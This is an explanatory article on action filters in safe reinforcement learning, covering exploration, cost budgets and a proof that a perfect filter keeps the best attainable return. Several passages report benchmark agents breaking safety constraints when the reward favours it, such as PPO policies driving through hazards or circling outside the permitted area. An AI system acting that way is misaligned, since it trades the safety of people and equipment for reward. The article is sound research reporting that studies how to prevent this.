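# Unsafe actions from exploration in reinforcement learning, and whether filtering them destabilises learning

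## Reinforcement learning with an action filter: the parts and the terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Some of the actions it tries are dangerous, such as driving a robot into a wall or steering a car out of its lane. An action filter is software that checks each action before it takes effect, lets the safe ones through, and changes or blocks the rest. Engineers can run the filter during training as well as afterwards. This keeps the training safe, but it also means that the agent learns from actions it did not choose, and researchers disagree about whether this destabilises the learning.

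In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a controller in simulation to fly the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, through a figure-eight in five seconds. They set the position limits 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would cross a limit at the ends of the loops. Without a filter or a penalty for crossing, 82.8% of the training steps broke a limit on position, speed, tilt or rate of turn. With a filter, a penalty for actions the filter had to correct, and safe starting positions, the share fell to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers softened the limits inside the filter so that it would always find a solution. Describing how the filter affected learning requires a few more terms.

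### State, action, reward and policy

Time is divided into steps, fifty per second for the simulated drone. At each step the agent receives the state, which for the drone is twelve numbers describing its position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn. The agent then chooses an action, which is the thrust of each of the four rotors. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The drone's reward is exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres between the drone and the point on the path where it should be. The reward per step is 1 for perfect tracking, 0.995 for an error of 5 centimetres, and 0.61 for an error of half a metre.

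What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a lifetime of about two seconds. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report their results without discounting, so a perfect five-second flight scores 250.

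The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. A deterministic policy, μ(s), gives one action for each state s. A stochastic policy, π(a | s), gives a probability for each action a, and the agent draws its action from this distribution. For continuous actions such as thrusts, the distribution is usually a bell curve centred on a neural network's output, and its spread is one source of exploration. With a filter, "the action" can mean either the proposed action, which the policy outputs, or the executed action, which the environment receives after filtering.

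Most of these algorithms also learn a critic, which estimates future reward. This can be V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy, or Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy thereafter. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average. The algorithm trains the critic by reducing the gap between its estimate at one step and the sum of the reward received and the discounted estimate at the next step.

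Algorithms also differ in which experience they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learns only from actions that the current policy produced. An off-policy algorithm can learn from old records stored in a replay buffer, whichever policy produced them. Some systems use both approaches. In *FAITH* (2026), a filtering method for high-dimensional systems, PPO trains the policy for the task, while the filter and its safety critic learn from a replay buffer that keeps old unsafe and borderline moments.

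When a filter can replace the action a policy proposes, the algorithm's designer must choose which action to store for training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that the reward and next state always come from the executed action, but the algorithm can store either the proposed or the executed action with them. Storing the proposed action suits on-policy learning because the current policy chose that action. Storing the executed action describes the event correctly but credits the policy with a choice it did not make, which off-policy algorithms can tolerate but on-policy algorithms are not designed to handle.

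### The policy gradient in two forms

The policy's parameters, θ, are the weights of its neural network, and J(θ) is the expected return of the policy they define. The policy gradient, ∇J(θ), is the direction in which a small change in θ raises J fastest. Training repeatedly estimates this direction from experience and moves θ a small step along it. The formula for the estimate depends on the kind of policy.

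For a stochastic policy it is the score form:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

E stands for the average over the states the agent visits and the actions it draws. The term ∇ log π(a | s; θ), called the score, is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable in state s. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage A(s, a) is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction gives a larger step. For example, an action might be a single number drawn from a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent draws 0.8 and the advantage is 2, the score with respect to the centre is 0.8 and its product with the advantage is 1.6, so the update moves the centre up, towards 0.8. With an advantage of −2, the update would move the centre down, away from 0.8.

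For a deterministic policy there are no probabilities to adjust, and the deterministic form takes over:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇μ(s; θ) · ∇ₐQ(s, a) ], with a = μ(s; θ)

This is the chain rule. The factor ∇ₐQ(s, a) is the slope of the critic, or how the expected return changes with a small change in the action. The factor ∇μ(s; θ) is how the action changes with a small change in the parameters. If the critic slopes upward at the current action, the update raises the action.

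The score form needs one number for each sampled action and learns by comparing the actions it tried. The deterministic form uses the critic's slope at a single action, so it learns nothing if the critic is flat there. The score form's estimates can vary a great deal from sample to sample, which slows convergence even without a filter. Using the advantage in place of the raw return is one standard way to reduce that noise.

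### The safe action set

A filter must treat an action as unsafe if it makes a later violation unavoidable, even if it breaks no rule now. In their flights with a real Crazyflie, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues capped the speed along each axis at 2 metres per second and the tilt at 0.25 radians. A quadrotor holding its altitude at that tilt can brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs about 0.8 metres to stop from top speed. If it is 0.7 metres from a position limit and heading straight for it at top speed, it has broken no rule yet, but no permitted action can stop it in time. The filter needed to block an earlier action.

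*Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, and Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, stop to stress the same difference between meeting a constraint at one moment and being able to guarantee safety at every later one. The safe action set builds the future in. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define it in two steps:

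- Start from the failure states, those that must never occur. Let Ω* be the largest set of non-failure states within which some policy can keep the system for ever.
- In a state s inside Ω*, an action is safe if every state that could follow it also lies in Ω*.

Because of the word "every", this definition counts an action as unsafe even if it has only a one-in-a-million chance of leading out of Ω*. Many other approaches to safe reinforcement learning would allow such an action because its expected cost is small.

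Engineers rarely know this set exactly, so they work with a smaller set of actions they can verify. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the check may reject a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one. Some filters compute a set of permanently safe states beforehand and test whether the next state is in it. Such a filter is usually called a shield when the computation uses a model with finitely many states. The drone's filter instead simulates 20 steps ahead each time it acts, and searches for a path that ends in a region where a simple backup controller can hold the drone safely. Filters vary widely in how many safe actions they reject. A permissive filter intervenes rarely, and the most permissive filter changes an action only if it would take the system out of Ω*.

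### Three corrections

Suppose an action consists of two numbers, (u1, u2), each between −5 and 5, and is safe in the current state when u1 is at most 1. The policy proposes (3, 0), which is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues classify filters by what happens after such a proposal.

Masking removes unsafe actions from the choice. With a short list of actions, if the policy gives probability 0.5 to (3, 0), 0.3 to (1, 0) and 0.2 to (0, 0), the mask sets the first to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent never proposes (3, 0). For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues suggest scaling the whole range of the policy's output to fit the safe range. Their formula requires the two ranges to have the same centre. Here that means shrinking u1 from [−5, 5] to [−1, 1], which excludes safe values below −1 and turns an output of 3 into 0.6.

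Replacement swaps the unsafe action for another that need not depend on it. The substitute may be a fixed fallback, such as (0, 0), or a random draw from the safe set.

Projection moves the proposal to the nearest safe action, which it finds by solving a small optimisation problem. For (3, 0), the nearest safe action is (1, 0). The second number stays the same because it did not make the proposal unsafe.

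| Policy output | Masking by rescaling | Replacement with (0, 0) | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (3, 2) | (0.6, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| (5, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Rescaling changes even the safe output in the top row, but keeps all four outputs distinct. Projection leaves safe proposals unchanged but maps (3, 0) and (5, 0) to the same action, so the agent cannot tell them apart by their results. This is called action aliasing. Replacement with a fixed fallback causes more of it, because every unsafe proposal becomes the same action. The corrections also change which actions the agent experiences. If the policy draws u1 from a bell curve centred on 1, half of its proposals are unsafe, and projection maps that half to the single value 1. A fixed fallback maps it to the fallback action. Random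 replacement spreads it evenly over the safe set, so the agent explores more than it would by following the policy.

A common addition is the correction penalty, which is subtracted from the reward and grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract the squared distance times a weight. With a weight of 1, projecting (3, 0) to (1, 0) reduces the reward by 4 and projecting (5, 0) to (1, 0) reduces it by 16, so two proposals with the same physical result no longer earn the same reward.

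The learning algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy, a distinction that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues made precise in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). With the filter in the environment, the algorithm runs unchanged. It records (3, 0) as its action but observes the consequences of (1, 0). With the filter in the policy, the projection becomes the policy's last layer, the critic evaluates only safe actions, and the gradient has to pass back through the projection to reach θ. In recent robotics work, *FAITH* trains its task policy with the simpler arrangement, the filter in the environment. So does *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), in which two competing robots learn in 8,192 parallel simulations. Each policy proposes targets for twelve joints, and the simulator executes the filtered targets.

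### Four meanings of "destabilise"

Researchers who worry that a filter destabilises learning use "destabilises" to describe at least four different problems. A finding about one may have little bearing on the others, so each proof or experiment has to be judged against the problem it addresses.

One complaint is that a filter may bias the gradient estimate, so that on average it does not point in the direction of real improvement, or remove part of it, so that it is zero along a direction in which the policy could still improve. Gros and colleagues argue that projection can do this kind of damage when the algorithm ignores the projection, and that simple corrections repair the damage. Mathematical analysis can establish, without any training runs, whether a filter does such damage, but not how much the damage matters in practice.

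The return may never settle during training, or the same algorithm may do well with one random seed (the number that fixes all its chance events) and badly with another. Only repeated runs can show variation between seeds, and published figures often obscure it. The drone study trained each version with five seeds and tested it from a hundred starting positions, but its error ranges combine variation between seeds with variation between starting positions. A comparison without the filter is also essential. In the same study, unfiltered training failed to converge once the penalty for breaking a limit rose above 1. Constrained policy optimisation, a well-known method that builds the constraints into the learning problem and corrects no actions, did not converge on the task at all. Safe explorer, which moves unsafe actions to the nearest safe one but guards only against violations at the next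 step, did not converge either.

A run can also converge smoothly to a mediocre policy. Oh and colleagues say it is commonly believed that hard constraints during training limit the policy's final performance, and they set out to refute this. The fair comparison is with the best policy that never breaks a constraint. The drone's path leaves the permitted region, so no safe controller can score the full 250, and it would be wrong to attribute that shortfall to the filter's effect on learning.

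The last kind of instability is in the agent's behaviour while it acts, and it can occur even if learning was stable. The policy steers towards a limit, the filter pushes it back, and the policy steers towards the limit again. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, study this rapid switching, known as chattering, and measure it by how fast the control inputs change. Chattering can have almost no effect on the return, because the drone's reward depends only on position and includes no penalty for jerky flight. It still matters for safety, because the filter's guarantee relies on a model of the drone that may not hold when inputs change so quickly.

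## Why exploration proposes unsafe actions

A reinforcement-learning agent learns what an action is worth by taking it. Suppose that in some state an agent has tried one action and earned 0.6, and has never tried a second, which its critic initially estimates at 0.5. If the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will never try the second, even if the second would earn 1. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. But the second action might instead drive the robot into a wall, and the agent cannot tell from its own experience which will happen until it tries the action.

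Methods that use the score form of the policy gradient also require varied actions, because there is nothing to compare if the policy always produces the same one.

### Random choice, noise, entropy and optimism

The simplest exploration rule, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random from all those available. If ε = 0.1 and two of the ten available actions are unsafe, the chance of an unsafe random choice is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per step, or an average of 20 in 1,000 steps. The chance of no such choice in the first 100 steps is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. These figures leave out the other 90% of steps, on which the agent may take an unsafe action because its estimates are wrong.

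Designers can shrink ε over time. If ε is 1/t at step t, the expected number of unsafe random choices in 1,000 steps falls to about 1.5. But the agent also explores far less, so it may never learn about features of the environment that rarely appear (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*).

For continuous actions, exploration usually comes from the spread of the policy's bell curve, known as Gaussian noise. Take an action that consists of one number and is safe up to 1. The share of unsafe proposals depends on how many standard deviations separate the mean from the limit:

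| Mean of the policy | Standard deviation | Unsafe proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.9% |
| 1 | any | 50% |

The risk grows with the number of components in the action. Suppose an action has ten components with independent noise, each with an upper limit two standard deviations above its mean. Each component exceeds its limit only 2.3% of the time, but about 21% of proposals break at least one limit. With 17 components, the figure is 32%. The simulated humanoid in *CRAX*, a recent set of test tasks by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), has 17 action components. Their version of PPO squashes every component into a fixed range, which limits the force of the motors but doesn't keep the robot out of hazards.

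Training tends to narrow the bell curve as the policy settles on actions that have earned high rewards. Many algorithms counteract this with an entropy bonus. They measure how spread out the distribution is by its entropy, and add this, times a small coefficient, to the quantity they maximise. A bell curve with standard deviation σ has entropy ln σ + 1.42, so halving σ lowers the entropy by 0.69. In the example above, the bonus therefore favours a standard deviation of 1 over 0.5, although the wider curve produces seven times as many unsafe proposals.

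Removing the bonus can sharply reduce reward. Tomilin and colleagues varied its coefficient on a task in which a robot pushes a block to a goal, using a form of PPO that also holds average cost to a budget. The final reward was 4.7 with no bonus, 25.3 with a coefficient of 0.005 and 70.1 with 0.02, while the cost stayed close to the budget throughout. With FOCOPS, another algorithm that limits cost, the reward fell from 53.5 to 29.3 as the coefficient rose. These are averages over only three seeds, but they make it hard to recommend less exploration as a general fix for unsafe proposals.

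Optimism is a more directed way to explore. The R-max algorithm adds a bonus, equal to the largest possible reward, to every action whose results the agent does not yet know well, so the agent seeks out whatever is least familiar. An untried step off a cliff gets the same bonus as an untried step across a field. Amodei and colleagues suggest that exploration with a consistent plan could do more harm than random actions. An optimistic agent can go straight across a wide safety margin that a random walk would cross only through a run of bad luck.

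These rules use a probability, a standard deviation, an entropy coefficient or a record of what the agent has already tried, but none of the rules includes the constraint. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions".

### When the reward favours unsafe actions

Unsafe proposals often persist as the noise shrinks, because the reward keeps rising up to the limit and past it. The policy gradient then moves the mean towards the limit. Once the mean reaches the limit, half of all proposals are unsafe, however narrow the bell curve is. If the mean moves past the limit, reducing the noise makes a larger share of proposals unsafe.

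Tomilin and colleagues show this happening in a task where a small robot collects goals in an arena with hazards. In one episode, a policy trained by ordinary PPO drove through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a policy trained to limit safety violations went round most of them and reached 31. In another task, the robot earns reward for circling at a set radius. At the hardest level, PPO's policy circled at that radius outside the permitted area for the whole episode.

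*CRAX* builds on *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used benchmark that reports the cost of each algorithm as a multiple of the allowed limit. Tomilin and colleagues made the inherited navigation tasks harder, so the scores on these are not comparable. They trained PPO for 500 million steps with no filter and no penalty, and then measured its cost per episode against a budget of 25:

| Task | Cost at the easiest level | Cost at the hardest level |
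|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 100.4 | 192.7 |
| Push a block among hazards | 227.7 | 461.3 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 45.0 | 99.4 |
| Reach with a two-link arm | 84.8 | 105.6 |
| Run under a speed limit (humanoid) | 1,153.0 | 606.5 |
| Walk with some feet off the ground (six-legged robot) | 59.5 | 135.9 |
| Move under a low ceiling (humanoid) | 20.2 | 53.8 |
| Walk between hazards on a path | 15.0 | 36.7 |

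PPO stayed within the budget on two tasks at the easiest level and on none at the hardest. In some tasks the cost grows with how far the robot enters a hazard, so it is not a simple count of violations. The figures describe the finished policy, so they measure what the reward encourages, not how much harm the agent did while learning. The 82.8% from the unfiltered drone is a better measure of unsafe steps during training.

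*CAPSULE* (2026) found the same conflict on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The algorithm that violated the safety constraints most also collected more reward, because it did not keep to them.

### Safe exploration as a research problem

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that most exploration guarantees assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot take off again after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore defined safety as the ability to return to the starting state. A policy is safe at level δ if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment, a return policy can bring it back to that state with probability at least δ.

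The test used a simulated rover and a height map of a real area of Mars, two kilometres by one. The rover could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater, and over 15,000 steps it reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units of entropy. A strict constraint (δ = 0.98) more than doubled that reduction, to 7,680, and looser ones raised it further, to 12,660 at δ = 0.90 and 35,975 at δ = 0.70. This is early evidence that restricting exploration need not slow learning. However, the result depends on the trap being permanent. In a simulator that puts the robot back at the start after each failure, the unconstrained explorer could have carried on.

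Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that, under their definition, individual actions cannot always be sorted into safe and unsafe. Suppose an action carries a 1% risk of a crash and the agent must keep at least an 80% chance of survival (δ = 0.8). The agent can take the action 22 times but not 23, so whether the action is acceptable depends on how often the policy repeats it. A filter can judge actions one at a time because its safe action set excludes any action with even a 1% risk.

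In their 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández divided methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores. In several methods of the second kind, a teacher advises the agent. One of these, by Geramifard and colleagues, is effectively an action filter. A function tests whether an action would have catastrophic results, and the agent carries out the action if it passes or the teacher's action if it fails. García and Fernández saw two weaknesses in this method that still apply to filters today: someone has to specify the forbidden states correctly, and the test needs at least a partial model of the system.

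Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). They noted that engineers often use a hard-coded override, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Their other suggestions included letting the agent explore freely within a region where every mistake is recoverable, and allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, such as a helicopter dive that the policy could pull out of. They also considered asking a human to check risky actions, but thought these might be too numerous or come too fast.

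Researchers have not agreed to define safety as reversibility. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, November 2019), consider reversibility a useful rule of thumb in some robotics problems but flawed in general, because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. They recommend stating safety requirements as constraints, separately from the reward.

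### What the learner has to know in advance

A learner with no prior knowledge cannot avoid every unsafe action. García and Fernández explain that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. Cleverer exploration does not remove the problem. Suppose an agent faces two untried corridors, one of which ends in a drop, with nothing to indicate which. If it goes left with probability p, it falls with probability p when the drop is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right, so in at least one of these cases its chance of falling is at least a half. The agent can avoid both risks only by staying where it is, but then it learns nothing about either corridor.

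Cohen and colleagues proved a much more general result about agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in any environment a computer program could describe. Such an agent must try every alternative infinitely often, because there is always some environment, consistent with everything it has seen, that would reward that alternative richly. If an opportunity for self-destruction keeps recurring, with a chance of success that stays above some fixed positive number, the agent will eventually destroy itself. Otherwise, such opportunities must stop arising, which Cohen and colleagues regard as incapacitation for an advanced agent in the real world. The theorem assumes that no course of action gives nearly maximal reward for ever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

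This result concerns infinite time and an extremely demanding kind of agent, so it doesn't give a violation rate for a week of PPO. In practice, it means the designer must either rule out some environments beforehand or let someone else take the risks. Cohen and colleagues take the second approach, with an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

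Most engineers take the first. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, had an agent explore cautiously outwards from a set of points already known to be safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, did this for continuous states and actions, and were explicit about what they had to assume:

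- The engineer supplies an initial policy that is safe in some small region, though perhaps nowhere else.
- A statistical model predicts the next state with error bars. With high probability, the truth lies within the error bars for every state and action, throughout learning.
- Similar actions in similar states have similar results, and the engineer knows a bound on how quickly the results can diverge. Without this, data from safe states would reveal nothing about the states next to them.

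Safety here means being able to return to a target, such as a pendulum standing upright. The method relies on a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Consider the region of states where v is at most c. If v falls at every step from every state in this region under the current policy, a system that starts there stays there and ends up at the target.

The algorithm has only predictions of the next state, so it checks the worst case. Suppose v is 0.50 now and the model predicts 0.40 for the next step, give or take 0.15. The worst case is 0.55, so v might rise, and the safe region cannot yet extend to this state. After more measurements nearby, the error might shrink to 0.05. The worst case would then be 0.45, and the state would pass the check. In practice, the algorithm checks a grid of states and requires a small extra margin to cover the states between grid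 points.

The rule for exploratory actions is looser: they may raise v if the worst-case outcome is still inside the current safe region, because the current policy can then bring the system back. Among the actions that meet this condition, the algorithm picks the one with the widest error bars. It records the result, updates the model, improves the policy and recomputes the safe region. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this procedure stays safe with high probability. They also proved that, after finitely many measurements, it explores at least as much as a comparison method that already knows the dynamics inside the safe set to a given accuracy.

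The experiment used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from a large tilt. The starting model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown well beyond its initial size, the policy performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. The practical algorithm dropped the guarantee on exploration and used narrower error bars than the theory required. The size of the grid is a more serious obstacle. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum with an angle and a speed needs 10,000 points, while a drone with twelve state variables would need 10²⁴.

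*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that instead predicts a whole path, with error bars, each time the agent acts. The path must end in a region where safe actions remain available. The drone's filter has a similar structure.

### Penalties and cost budgets

Many methods for safe reinforcement learning need neither a model nor an initial safe policy, but let the agent violate the constraint and teach it to do so less. The simplest subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent violates the constraint. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty in advance. One that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything. This difficulty appears in experiments by Tomilin and colleagues, who subtracted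 the cost from PPO's reward with the same weight in every task. At the easiest level, the goal-reaching robot ended with a cost of 10.2, well under the budget of 25, and lost about a quarter of its reward, while the block-pushing robot still had a cost of 150.8.

With a cost budget, the designer sets a limit d instead of guessing weights. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most d. A common technique is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is over the budget and lowers it when the cost is under. With this method, which Tomilin and colleagues call PPOLag, the block-pushing robot finished with a cost of 17.6.

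However, the budget limits only the average cost per episode. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets a budget of 25 exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* gives the example of keeping the probability of hitting a rock below a threshold. If the threshold is 1%, a policy can comply and still hit the rock about 100 times in 10,000 episodes. That rate may be acceptable for scratches on a robot's casing but not for collisions with people. García and Fernández also warn that constraints of this kind do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

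The policy also doesn't have to meet the budget while it is still learning. In the experiments with PPOLag, λ starts at zero, so the first updates optimise reward alone, and λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend judging algorithms by their average cost throughout training as well as by the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four algorithms with budgets overshot them during training. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, all four met the budget at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier. One of the three, P3O, overshot by more than the entire budget on average. On the block-pushing and circling tasks, all four overshot noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the agent's need to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

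*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes a method for reducing these early violations by adding the remaining safety budget to the state and adjusting the budget during training. The method reduced violations during training, but an initial burst remained. A smaller starting budget reduced this burst but did not eliminate it.

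## Proofs about the best policy attainable behind a filter

An agent trained with penalties or cost budgets can still violate constraints while it learns. A sound action filter prevents violations from the first step, and Oh and colleagues proved that such a filter need not lower the return the agent can eventually reach. Their theorem covers the best policy that training could find given unlimited time, but not how smoothly training runs.

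### The theorem

The theorem compares two decision problems. The first, the safety-critical decision process, has no filter. Its solution is the policy with the highest expected return among those that avoid the failure states for ever with probability 1. Oh and colleagues show that a policy meets this safety condition exactly when it chooses only from the safe action set in every state of Ω*, the largest set of states that can be kept safe. No practical algorithm can train on this problem directly, because the agent would have to know the safe actions before trying any.

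The second problem is the filtered decision process. The agent can propose any action, but each proposal a in state s passes through the most permissive filter, φ, which meets two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the agent proposes.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The reward and the next state both come from φ(s, a), so the filter is part of the environment.

Suppose a machine has three speeds and returns to the same state after every step. Slow earns 0.8 per step and medium earns 1. Fast earns 5 but can break the machine, so the filter replaces it with slow.

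| Proposed action | Executed action | Reward in the filtered process |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0.8 |
| Medium | Medium | 1 |
| Fast | Slow | 0.8 |

The theorem makes three claims about the filtered process:

1. Training is safe. Whatever algorithm the designer uses, and however bad its early policies are, the system never leaves Ω*.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges on this one.
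3. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

At a discount factor of 0.9, running at medium speed forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and no safe policy can do better. Suppose training stops at a policy that proposes medium 90% of the time and fast 10% of the time. The filter replaces fast with slow, so the machine runs at medium speed 90% of the time and at slow speed 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.98 per step, which gives a return of 9.8. This is 0.2 below both the best return in the filtered process and the return of the best safe policy.

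The words "the same filter" matter because, if the filter replaced fast with medium, a policy that always proposed fast would be optimal in the filtered process but would wreck the machine as soon as someone removed the filter.

### Why the best return stays the same

The first claim follows from the first condition on the filter. Training starts in Ω*, and every executed action leads to another state in Ω*, so the system stays there.

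The proof of the second claim relies on the filtered process being an ordinary decision process, with fixed rules and bounded rewards. In this process, choosing "fast" has the same effect as choosing "slow". An algorithm's usual convergence proof therefore still applies, provided that the proof's conditions on exploration and step sizes also hold in the filtered process.

The third claim relies on the Bellman equation, which describes the best value V attainable from each state:

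V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over safe actions in the safety-critical process and over all proposals in the filtered process, where φ(s, a) replaces a on the right-hand side. The two maxima are equal. Each proposal acts exactly like some safe action, so the additional proposals cannot raise the maximum. For example, fast only adds a second 0.8 to the list. The filter cannot lower the maximum either, because the agent can still propose every safe action, including medium, which still earns 1.

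The two problems therefore have the same Bellman equation. It has only one bounded solution, because applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for V multiplies the gap between them by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, a gap of 10 shrinks to at most 9, then 8.1, and so on toward zero. So the best value is the same in both problems.

The last step is to translate the trained policy back into the original problem. The probability that the machine executes a given safe action is the sum of the probabilities of all the proposals that the filter turns into that action. These sums define a policy that uses only safe actions, and it visits the same states and earns the same rewards as the trained policy behind its filter.

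The argument holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one, so projection and a fixed fallback have the same best return. Rescaling the policy's output violates the second condition because it also changes safe actions. The best return is still unchanged if the rescaled range covers every safe action, but it did not in the earlier example with two-number actions.

A correction penalty also leaves the best return unchanged if the policy can avoid unsafe proposals, since a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs the penalty. A policy that samples its actions from a bell curve centred on the limit keeps being penalised for half of its proposals.

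### What the assumptions require

The most demanding assumption is that a perfect filter exists and the engineer has it, which requires knowing Ω* exactly. According to Oh and colleagues, dynamic programming can compute this set only for systems with at most six continuous state variables. The simulated drone has twelve, and their experiments used neural approximations. *FAITH* applies the theorem to a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints, but states that its learned filter is only approximately perfect, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the deployed controller. An imperfect filter breaks the first claim if it passes an unsafe action, and can lower the best return if it blocks a safe one.

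The filter must also stay the same over time. If it replaced fast with slow early in training and with medium later, the reward for proposing fast would rise from 0.8 to 1, and the agent's early records would be misleading. Many practical filters change. *FAITH* trains its filter alongside the policy and holds it fixed only during each policy update, and the safe region in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method grows as the agent collects data. The convergence claim applies to such systems only once the filter stops changing.

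Training must start inside Ω*, because from any state outside it every policy has some chance of failure. No filter can guarantee safety there, and there may be no safe action to project onto. A designer can choose safe starting positions in a simulator, but a hard push can knock a real robot out of Ω*. *FAITH* handles such states by training its filter to minimise the squared distance from the proposed action plus λ times the predicted harm. When every action is harmful, the ideal version of this filter picks an action whose predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. If an action consists of two numbers, each between −5 and 5, then D² is 200, so λ = 1,000 limits the excess to at most 0.2.

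Bounded reward is the easiest condition to meet. The drone's reward always lies between 0 and 1. A reward of −d², where d is the distance from the path, has no lower limit in open space, but it has one if the filter confines the drone to a room.

The theorem also depends on defining safety as zero probability of failure. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example that uses a cost budget of 0.5 instead. The best policy within this budget chooses between a risky action and another action with equal probability, so its expected cost and expected reward are both 0.5. A hard filter always blocks the risky action, so the agent can never find this policy.

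When some risk is acceptable, there may be no single most permissive filter. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each containing an action with a 10% risk of failure, and the total risk must not exceed 5%. A filter can allow the action in either the left room or the right room, for a total risk of 5%, but allowing it in both would bring the risk to 10%. Neither choice is more permissive than the other. The problem arises because the limit applies to the total risk across all possible outcomes, but the filter observes only the outcome that occurs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that there is usually no single most permissive filter when some risk is allowed.

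The theorem covers a single agent in a world with fixed rules, but an opponent who is also learning changes those rules. *Turning Safety into Competence* proves a separate result for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its proposals, then neither can gain by switching to any other safe policy. This is because a player with a better safe policy could have proposed its actions, and the filter would have let them through. The result assumes that both players stick to safe actions, so it does not cover an opponent who takes unsafe ones. It also does not show that training will find such a pair of policies.

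### The cost of an over-cautious filter

Suppose the machine's filter is too cautious and also replaces medium with slow. Every proposal then earns 0.8, and the best attainable return falls from 10 to 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. At a discount factor of 0.99, it falls from 100 to 80.

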